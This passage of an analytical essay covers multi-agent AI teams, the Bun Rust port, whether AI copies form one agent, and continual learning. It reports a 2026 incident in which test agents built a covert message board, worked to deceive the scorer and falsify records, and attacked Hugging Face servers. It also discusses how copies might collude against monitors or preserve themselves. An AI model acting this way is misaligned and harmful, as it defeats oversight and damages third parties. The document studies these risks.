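Much of this gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help apply enough tokens to the problem. That is an advantage when a job is too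 big for one context, but it doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent given the same number of tokens.

### Teams with the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams while holding the tools, prompts and total computing budget constant. The study used nine AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members work alone and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the members debate each other. A hybrid team has a lead, but its members can also exchange messages.

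The table shows single agents' average success rate on each task, followed by the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team. For example, centralised teams raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
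| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%. The small differences for command-line tasks and software repair could easily be due to chance, because each test used only 20 problems.

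Records of the runs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one instance to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages between instances used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task. In financial analysis, one instance can study the news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effects on operations, without any of them having to wait for the others.

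Kim and colleagues gave the two tasks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for Minecraft, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast. The tasks differed in how much each step depended on the one before. This agrees with Anthropic's advice that multi-agent systems suit work with many independent parts and are less suited to most coding.

The researchers also concluded that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, better AI models will keep reducing the number of existing tasks for which a team is useful, which would fit Shah's forecast about integrated systems. But the evidence for the threshold is fairly weak. It rests on a statistical estimate of how the effect of adding agents changes with a single agent's success rate. After accounting for having only six benchmarks, the researchers treated this estimate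 as a directional pattern rather than a confirmed effect. In the table, a single agent's success rate on office tasks is well above 45%, yet decentralised teams did slightly better.

They also estimated that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks overall, compared with 53% for single agents.

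A smaller experiment in web research compared teams that mixed different AI models with teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly thanks to their stronger members. However, all of these were general models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the components Drexler originally imagined, each trained for its own job.

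### How teams go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 types of failure in records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. An April 2025 version of the study, based on more than 200 runs, attributed about 42% of failures to how people had specified the system, 37% to poor coordination between agents and 21% to poor checking of the results. The researchers argued that better AI models alone won't fix these problems, because many come from how the agents are organised.

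That may be partly out of date, since the models in those runs included GPT-4o and Claude 3. A catalogue of failures also can't show that a single agent would have succeeded. A 2026 study by Xu and colleagues offers more direct evidence. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the study found that simpler single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or beat multi-agent systems at much lower cost. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also mentions research on debating agents in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

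More communication therefore isn't always the solution. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what goes wrong when agents discuss a problem over several rounds, and finds that one failure can have several interacting causes. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so we can't tell from it how often teams recover from the same mistakes.

The best team size also depends on the job. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of AI agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Beyond that, each extra agent brought less benefit and required more coordination. Kim and colleagues thought the limit was only three or four agents under a fixed budget, because in a larger team each agent would have too few tokens left to reason well.

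### Moving Bun to Rust

Jarred Sumner used far more instances than that to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Bun was written in the programming language Zig, and he wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. There were 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite them. He explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) how instances of Claude did it in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

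Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Other instances of Claude worked out when the program could safely free each piece of memory. After a trial on 3 files, he started the system on all 1,448.

Within about two minutes, the instances were interfering with one another. One set aside unfinished changes in their shared folder, another restored them, and a third command discarded all unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude add a ban on such commands to the instructions. He then divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 instances on each.

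At least two other instances reviewed the code that each instance wrote. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One of them found code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the result ran at first. Instances then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors before working through the failures in Bun's existing tests.

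Sumner ran about 50 workflows in all, each a loop of writing, reviewing and correcting. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output. When he found a problem, he usually had Claude change the workflow that produced it instead of fixing the code by hand.

Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on the new version since June, and that it started 10% faster on Linux but hardly anyone had otherwise noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. This confirms that Anthropic released the port, but not that it has fewer bugs than the original.

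### Which view the port fits

The port's organisation resembles Drexler's services. Each instance had a bounded job, separate instances checked the work, and a person chose the goal and revised the plan. But where Drexler had imagined specialised systems in 2019, the port used Claude to write the guide, translate the files, review the translations and edit the workflows. The roles differed mostly in their instructions and context.

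The port was unusually easy to divide, so it doesn't refute Ngo's doubt that complex tasks divide neatly. Sumner had spent a year writing the first version of Bun himself and had already decided how its parts fit together. He kept that design and asked for a close translation, so each file had an original to copy. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, and could check the Rust version without changes. Sumner also gave 64 instances enough tokens to do their work, whereas Kim and colleagues made their teams share a fixed budget. Designing a program like Bun from nothing would be a better test of Ngo's argument.

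Someone who holds the agent view could reply that the whole system behaved like one agent, since it worked towards a single result for 11 days and found ways around obstacles. In Soares's behaviourist sense, the system did want a working Rust version. But much of that persistence came from the workflows, the tests and Sumner, all of which were open to inspection and change.

We can't tell from the division of labour whether the instances had aims of their own. Sumner wrote that the Claude that wrote the code wanted it accepted, while the Claude that reviewed it wanted to find problems. These opposing aims came with the roles he had assigned, and both served his project. The instances that disrupted each other's work at the start weren't necessarily rivals either, since they could have had the same aim and not known what the others were doing.

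*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that practical systems will set AI competitors, critics and monitors against one another, and Drexler relies on this opposition to prevent collusion. He also recommends varied training and limits on communication. Sumner's reviewers had restricted information, but they were copies of the same AI model as the writers. They showed that one copy will report another's mistakes when told to look for them. However, an ordinary memory error gives neither copy a reason to stay silent, so the port didn't test whether a reviewer would still report a problem that training had given both copies a reason to hide.

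## Do copies of one AI model act as a single agent?

The instances that ported Bun to Rust all ran on Claude's weights, and some of them reviewed code that others had written. If copies of an AI model are one agent, that agent was reviewing its own work. Omohundro and Bostrom would count copies as one agent when they serve the same goals, but people disagree about when copies serve the same goals, and even about what to call "the AI".

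### What could count as the individual

*The Pando Problem* (2025), by AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah whose roughly 47,000 genetically identical trunks grow from one root system. By some estimates Pando is the largest organism on Earth, yet if someone chops down one trunk, the others stay standing. Whether it is one individual or 47,000 depends on the question. People rarely face this problem with each other because a person's body, memories and motives nearly always go together, but in AI systems they can be separate.

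Suppose three shops use the coding system that fixed the tax bug. At least five things could count as the individual they are dealing with.

| Candidate | What holds it together | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One set of numbers, which all three shops' systems use | Deleting every copy of the numbers |
| An instance | The context of a single run | The end of the run |
| The character | A recognisable manner and set of values, which training and instructions produce | Training or instructions that replace it |
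| An instance with its harness and notes | A stored record that each new run reads | Erasing the record |
| All the copies together | Shared weights, and any communication between copies | Stopping every copy, or perhaps cutting them off from each other |

Kulveit points out that the same weights can support different characters, such as a polite assistant and a sneaky one. He also thinks developers could probably recreate a character fairly well by fine-tuning a different AI model. He adds all frontier AI systems taken together as a wider candidate for the single agent. Because their training is similar, they might push the world in one direction without a common plan, much as European colonists did.

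What self-preservation would mean for an AI, and therefore whether it would resist being switched off, depends on whether we take the AI to be its weights, its character or a group of copies. A system with the goal of preserving its weights would have reason to resist retraining but not the end of a conversation. If its goal were to preserve its character, it could accept a successor that behaved the same way, and it might try to get its own writing into the successor's training data. A group of copies with a common goal could give up individual members as readily as a beehive does.

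Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise a similar problem in law. They argue that when an AI agent harms someone, a court must first establish which AI did it. They think this will be unusually hard because AI systems can copy, split and merge, and because what looks like one agent today is often a collection of instances running on several AI models. A court needs someone to hold responsible, whereas the dispute between the agent view and the services view depends on whether the parts serve one set of goals.

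### Shared values and memories

In his 2023 update to CAIS, Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Kokotajlo answered that this prediction had failed in the sense that mattered. People who expected AI to be an agent had always expected it to copy itself, so the number of copies did not show that Drexler was right. Kokotajlo said the case would be different if the millions of AIs had different values, formed factions and struggled for power. But copies of ChatGPT had the same values and memories, and OpenAI upgraded them all together. He suspected that a ChatGPT scheming to take over the world would have less internal conflict than he did.

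Barnett replied that the copies of GPT-4 did not act as a unit the way a brain's neurons do. GPT-4 didn't plot or coordinate with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals. It was a bounded service, as Drexler had predicted. Barnett accepted that millions of copies of some later model might form a coalition, but he saw no clear trend in that direction. He also doubted that the copies' values were identical, since a prompt can change what a copy pursues. He considered it speculative to say that groups of GPT-4 instances would have no factions, since nobody had yet seen such groups coordinate.

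Kokotajlo agreed that some of a copy's values came from its prompt. He expected this to matter less over time, partly because companies were trying to train values into the weights and partly because training might put unintended values there. He couldn't see what else would divide the copies enough to cause conflict.

Kokotajlo listed ways in which copies resemble each other, while Barnett asked whether they act together. Copies share the memories stored in their weights during training, but not what each has processed since its run began. The instances working on Bun got in each other's way even though they shared a project. Copies with the same values can also be rivals, like two chess robots that are each trying to win.

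Barnett's evidence was also limited, because copies of GPT-4 in 2023 mostly ran in separate chats with no way to reach one another. Their failure to coordinate showed little about what copies would do if they could communicate.

### A fault that every copy misses

Copies can make a check fail without acting together. Suppose ten reviewers examine a program, and each misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the reviewers are copies that respond identically, all ten miss it 20% of the time.

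Real copies fall between identical and independent, because their contexts differ and their output is partly random. But even partial sameness removes most of the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses a fault 20% of the time, and half of those misses come from a blind spot in the shared weights while the other half are independent. All ten reviewers will then miss the fault at least 10% of the time, nearly a million times as often as ten independent reviewers would. Adding nine reviewers to the first therefore only halves the risk, from 20% to about 10%.

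The blind spot that led ten reviewers to approve the same faulty program requires no goal, though the result could look like collusion to an outsider. Collusion would require the reviewers to notice the fault, prefer that nobody else find out, and expect each other to keep quiet. Instructions to look for errors, like those Sumner gave his reviewers, may reduce the blind spot.

### Would separate systems join forces?

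Drexler argued in 2019 that a system of many agents is structurally different from a single agent. Even if every member is perfectly rational, the whole need not maximise any utility function. For example, suppose three planning systems vote on three designs for a lunar lander. From best to worst, the first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each system's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking to pursue.

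He also thought people could easily disrupt collusion among highly intelligent systems. Systems with different roles may not benefit from the same deception, and systems with competing tasks can gain by exposing each other. Systems that can't communicate freely will also find it hard to agree on what to hide. Collusion becomes more fragile as more systems have to take part. For example, if each of 20 systems independently has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that they all keep it is only about 36%.

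Yudkowsky replied in an online discussion that it was hubris to expect this to work on 20 entities much smarter than people. He argued that they would find a way to cooperate if they could all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Each could predict the others' behavior and choose to cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return, so they wouldn't need similar goals or an elaborate scheme.

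Another participant objected that AI systems with unrelated goals would have no more reason to ally with each other than with people. Yudkowsky answered that the systems could model each other's reasoning well enough to rely on a bargain, and that people couldn't join it because they couldn't model the systems as well.

Drexler wanted something closer to a theorem before anyone dismissed promising approaches on these grounds. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He granted that people might be able to keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that such systems could protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler thought they could, by helping people plan and build defences before the stronger systems arrived. He also questioned whether it made sense to ask if language models that only predict text would cooperate, since they have no stake in the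 result.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong for systems that care about outcomes and can predict one another. Copies of a single AI model may be able to predict one another without being especially intelligent, because each copy is a good guide to what the others will do. *The Pando Problem* describes how they could therefore coordinate without exchanging messages. If a system expects others like it to take a certain action, that can give it a reason to do the same. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. Staging a fight is easy, but having a real one is hard because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left will do.

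Drexler's argument is therefore stronger for varied systems than for copies. The 36% in the example above assumes that each system decides independently. If 20 copies all decide alike, they in effect make one decision, and the chance that the secret holds returns to 95%. Yet companies often deploy many copies of the same AI model, as Sumner did.

### The message board

In July 2026, many copies found a way to communicate that nobody had intended to give them. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a target program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. Statements about what the agents believed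 or hoped are based on their written reasoning, which the transcripts include.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to get the flag. One agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents as folder names in a shared store of software, and it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

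The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not actually set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive the scorer, such as replacing the target program with an easier one or falsifying the record of their actions.

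The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. The agents attacked its servers to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found that uploading a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated files. Hundreds of others left their own projects to help, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

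OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to understand the scorer. That explanation fits their situation better, since they could already calculate the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

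### One agent or a coalition?

Some of the agents' behaviour does suggest a common aim. Several volunteered to crash their own target programs to test whether easier versions would load instead, even though they would almost certainly fail their tasks if that didn't work. Before submitting their work, others left behind scripts that would send the board information about the scorer after the agents themselves had stopped running and could gain nothing from it.

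The group also had leaders. A second agent with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget took over the founder's notes and began to organise the others. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. METR judged that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved, even if it ran for a very long time.

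But the agents treated each other as separate parties. When they found the board, many expressed great excitement at discovering other agents. They gave themselves names, traded favours and developed rules for stopping or vetoing one another's plans. The rules often worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky proposal. Another complained that someone reckless or hostile had overwritten its work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted keys so that others could check their signatures.

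The sacrifices also had limits. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and pressed at least one by pointing out that it had already lost any chance of a valid score. Such an agent gives up little by risking its task. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own script a few minutes before submitting because it calculated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also quotes an agent that recognised another's activity on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part.

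About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one AI model, which OpenAI described as a research model not intended for release. Being instances of the same model probably helped them work together. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context, and two of them apparently invented the same kind of personal mailbox independently, about five hours apart. But the other 5% were instances of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents didn't need identical weights to join. Identical weights weren't enough either, since most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board. The group formed among agents that could communicate, so shared weights did not determine which agents belonged to it.

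A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why they were willing to help, but METR did not investigate this. METR also had to rely on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and warned that these instances might have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The number of agents that took part is stronger evidence than any single account of how they worked together.

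The incident weakens Barnett's side of the 2023 exchange, because AI instances have now coordinated on a large scale without anyone asking them to. But they acted more like the coalition he thought possible than like a single agent. Many had their own reason to want a way past the scorer, and some put their own tasks first when those conflicted with the shared effort. A coalition of 700 instances can still do as much damage to Hugging Face as a single agent running 700 copies.

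It also shows how much Drexler's argument depends on the conditions he set. The agents had separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but they combined within hours of finding a way to communicate. Nearly all of them were copies of one AI model. Their tasks did not compete, so an agent that found a way to deceive the scorer lost nothing by telling the others.

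## Learning during use and continuous existence

An agent that joined the message board late could use what earlier agents had discovered, even if those agents had stopped running. The discoveries were saved in messages and files, not in the AI model's weights. To judge whether an AI system learns during use or exists continuously, we need to know which of its parts last.

### Four ways to learn

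Suppose the coding system discovers, while fixing the tax bug, that the shop's tests fail whenever two of them run at once. It could learn this in four ways.

The simplest way to retain the discovery is to keep it in the context. The instance will then run the tests one at a time for the rest of the run. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes this kind of learning in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). When he wrote essays with language models, a model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs would be bad. They improved once he had rewritten a paragraph and shown it to the model. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

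The harness can also save a note about the tests for later instances to read. Or the developer can collect records from many customers and use them to train the next version of the AI model, which might be better at detecting tests that interfere with each other. Finally, the system could update its own weights during or soon after the job.

| Mechanism | What changes | What survives the end of the run | Who can use it later |
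|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in context | One instance's context | Nothing, unless the harness saves the context | No one |
| Written notes | Files or a database in the harness | The notes | Any instance that reads them |
| Periodic retraining on pooled experience | The weights of the next version | Whatever training absorbed from the records | Everyone who uses the next version |
| Weight updates during use | The weights of the working system | The new weights, if the operator keeps them | Any instance that runs on them |

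*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts notes and weights into a single definition. At stage *n*, a system has weights θₙ and a lasting state sₙ, which the harness stores. It uses its experience eₙ to update one or both, which we can write as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here U is the update procedure. Notes change only s, while older research on neural networks was mainly about changing θ.

### Why pool experience?

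Drexler expected AI systems to learn mainly through retraining on pooled experience. His example was self-driving cars. The manufacturer gathers driving records from the whole fleet, trains better software and sends it to every car, instead of having each car learn on its own. With *N* copies at work, developers gather a given amount of experience *N* times as fast, and the training cost per copy is 1/*N* of the total.

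Suppose 1,000 instances each do 100 tasks a day. Together they gain experience from 100,000 tasks a day, which would take an agent learning alone almost three years. The difference matters most for rare events. If a fault occurs once in 50,000 tasks, the group encounters it about twice a day, while the lone agent encounters it about once in 500 days.

Pooling also reduces the human help needed per instance. If a system needs ten minutes of advice the first time it meets each of 600 kinds of situation, a lone learner takes up 100 hours of somebody's time. When 1,000 instances share the same advice, that comes to six minutes per instance. Drexler contrasted this with human education, where people spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics because no one can copy the skill from one person to another.

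But that sum holds only if all 100,000 tasks are equally useful to everyone. If the 1,000 instances work for 1,000 different shops, only 100 of those tasks involve the shop whose tests can't run together, and a lone learner at that shop would have seen all of them. Pooling helps enormously with whatever the jobs have in common, but not with knowledge that is useful at only one shop. The shop also may not want its suppliers' prices to end up in a model that its competitors use.

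### Learning on the job

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will have to learn mostly from its own experience. They think AI has nearly used up the human writing that can still improve a strong system, and that new theorems and technologies aren't in that writing. An AI trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

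They also expect an agent to have a single stream of experience that lasts for years, as an animal does. A health agent might track one person's sleep and diet for many months and adjust its advice as it learned what worked. A science agent might spend years looking for a new material, running simulations and suggesting experiments.

AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take AI past human examples. But its developers could gather that experience before release, using a proof checker to mark every attempt, as Drexler's development services would. The health agent needs a long history of one person, but that history could be stored in a file, and Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that adaptation may happen in the weights or in the context. So their essay supports learning from experience more strongly than it supports having each copy change its own weights.

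Patel makes a more direct argument for individual learning. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, and still hired people to edit transcripts because the models never learned his preferences. His best-known comparison is with a series of saxophone students who each get one attempt, after reading notes on what went wrong for the students before them. However good the notes become, no student will play well on a first attempt. In June 2025, he thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

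The comparison works well for skills that are hard to put into words, but it exaggerates how little a new instance knows. An instance that starts work on the shop's code is more like an experienced saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band. She can already play, and a page of notes about the band's arrangements could tell her much of what she still needs to know. Notes may not be enough to convey something like an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. How much a system needs to learn on the job therefore depends on how much of the required knowledge is missing from its weights and whether anyone could write it down.

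Patel expected copies of an AI to combine what they learned, so that in effect one AI would be learning every job in the world at once. This resembles Drexler's later account of fleet learning, in which separate instances share updates to their weights. The two accounts differ on when the learning happens and what it would lead to. Drexler describes a process that adds knowledge without creating a lasting individual, while Patel thinks a system that learned this way might quickly become superintelligent.

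### How far notes can go

*Prosaic Continual Learning* considers how a system could seem to learn on the job if nobody finds a good way to update its weights while it is in use. It suggests long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation, much as a company keeps going while its staff change.

There is some evidence that agents can learn during use without changes to their weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights finishes a task and is told only whether it succeeded. The system writes short insights from the experience, stores them and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. The researchers also gave two AI models each other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with no memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained nearly 7 points from Mistral Large's notes. What the agents had learned was therefore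 partly separable from the underlying model, so a shop could change its AI supplier and keep much of what its agent had learned.

Notes have faults of their own. Patel complained that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement after compacting its context, because the summary left out the reason for it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that retained experience saves agents from repeating exploration, but can also encourage them to skip checks that the current task needs. For example, an agent could keep following a note to run the shop's tests one at a time long after a programmer had fixed the conflict. Better notes could prevent some of these mistakes, and the researchers suggest training agents in how to use what they retain.

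### Teaching a model to update itself

Changing a model's weights should in principle capture what notes miss. The main difficulty is forgetting. A network stores everything in the same set of numbers, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic interference, since 1989.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called SEAL, in which an AI model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. A program then fine-tunes the model on that list and asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. If a list leads to better answers, further training makes the model more likely to write similar lists. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. The table shows how many questions it answered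 correctly after learning from one passage, or from 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone was almost useless. The model had to rework the material to learn from it, and after practice it reworked it slightly better than GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It still got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers chose passages that the model could fully understand in its context, so for a short text, supplying the text again would have been simpler and more accurate.

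A second test used visual puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. A very small model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. After practice, 72.5% of its attempts to update itself led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before practice. It got no correct answers when it only saw the examples in its context. But the test had only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings, and the model solved all eight when people designed the settings.

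Zweiger and colleagues then had the model learn one passage after another. Its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though they didn't collapse. The method was also slow. Testing a single update took 30 to 45 seconds, and the two rounds of practice for the first experiment involved 500 tests, or four to six hours if run one after another. Each passage also came with questions and correct answers for scoring the updates, which a system in everyday use would rarely have.

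Several later projects try to reduce the forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that evaluates each update and can reject it or scale it down. Another common remedy is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called a low-rank adapter. According to research cited in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), models trained this way forget less but also learn less.

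Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose changing the network's design. They compare today's language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. In their terms, the parts of a standard model update at only two speeds. Its attention mechanism responds to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Their design, Hope, replaces those layers with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, and the system can partly recover what they lose from slower blocks, which retain more. In tests where a model had to learn new categories of text one after another, a model with this design was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods tested, including in-context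 learning. These tests were proofs of concept and did not involve a working product.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for weight updates. Its system stores records of an agent's work and trains on them repeatedly in the background while the agent carries on. The repetition gets more out of each experience, which is useful because a real situation usually can't be repeated for practice. On one adversarial task, agents whose weights changed did better in later situations, and forgot less, than agents that relied on context. Reusing old records was critical to learning efficiently. Weight updates are usually expected to cause more forgetting, and one task isn't enough to show how often they would cause less.

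### Does any widely used system do this?

Apparently no widely used AI agent updates its weights for each user or instance. *Learning on the Job*, from July 2026, describes today's agents as built on models whose weights are fixed at release and rarely, if ever, change. In August 2026, Patel still wrote about what would happen "once we have continual learning", in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. A start-up called Engram claims that its models are "always training", which its founders discussed in an interview in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, but a company's description of its product on an investor's site isn't evidence of wide use.

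Some people in the industry had expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

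Developers face other obstacles besides forgetting. Each update needs training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks. Personal weights would also be expensive to run, because a computer serves an AI model efficiently when it produces thousands of answers at once from the same weights. Patel's rough estimate for one large model was more than 2,400 at a time, and he thought a user with private weights might need over 100 times as much computation per answer. A large company could generate enough work to use its own weights efficiently. Low-rank adapters might avoid much of the cost by letting many users share the main weights, but only if an adapter can hold what the system needs to learn.

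These costs suggest that individual learning may arrive first for organisations. A bank might have a model that learns from all its employees and from nobody else. The bank would see this as pooled learning, but to an outsider the model would look like an individual with its own history.

Such models would also differ from one another. Kokotajlo's argument that copies have the same values and memories depends on their having the same weights, and Patel expects AI systems to become more diverse once they learn from different experience. The version in use would also no longer be the tested one that Drexler valued. Patel argues that if a model's weights change every day, no test before release can settle whether it is safe, so regulators would do better to inspect it monthly or quarterly. He also worries that users could deliberately plant harmful behaviour in a model that learns from all of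 them.

### What it takes to persist

People may call a system continuous because its weights, notes, running process or purpose persists. Suppose a shop owner sets up an agent to answer suppliers' emails and reorder stock. The weights are a file, stored in a data centre, that thousands of other customers also use. The notes list which suppliers deliver late. The running process is a small program that waits for email. The purpose, to keep the shelves full within a monthly budget, is a line in an instruction file.

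The owner can remove any of these and leave the others. If she switches to another company's AI model, the notes should still help, as they did in the exchange between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. If she erases the notes, the agent will keep ordering, but less well. She can stop the program and restart it on a different machine without the suppliers noticing. If she deletes the line about the shelves, the model and notes remain and the program still runs, but the system has nothing to do unless training left some goal in the weights.

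Drexler accepts that lasting knowledge and skills will be valuable for complex work, but he denies that they require a lasting self, and thinks a self with a drive to preserve itself wouldn't help with the tasks. The shop's agent shows that he is right about knowledge, which can build up in a file for years even if no single run lasts more than a minute. But a purpose can persist in a file too, and Omohundro's reasons for an agent to avoid being switched off depend on its having a purpose, not a sense of self, so the example doesn't show that lasting purposes are harmless.

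### Agents that are always on

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, works roughly this way. People run it on their own computers and talk to it through ordinary messaging apps. It keeps its memory in text files, and a timer regularly starts the AI model to check whether anything needs attention.

Such an agent seems continuously present to its owner, but the model mostly isn't running. If the timer starts it every half hour and each check takes a minute, the model runs for 48 minutes a day, or about 3% of the time. Each check can be a fresh instance that learns what happened earlier by reading the files. This system passes the test for continuous existence in the table of five properties, because erasing what it stored would change how the next task goes. But it is also a series of short runs that start on a signal and stop when they finish, as Drexler's services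 do.

The bigger difference from the coding system that fixed the tax bug is the source of the agent's purpose. That system acted because a programmer had just typed a request. When a timer starts an agent at three in the morning, there is no new request, so the agent needs a standing purpose to judge what is worth doing. People can limit such an agent by writing an expiry date and a spending limit into its instructions. These limits are weaker if the agent can edit its instructions, and its goals may also drift over a long run.

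### How long is a 16-hour task?

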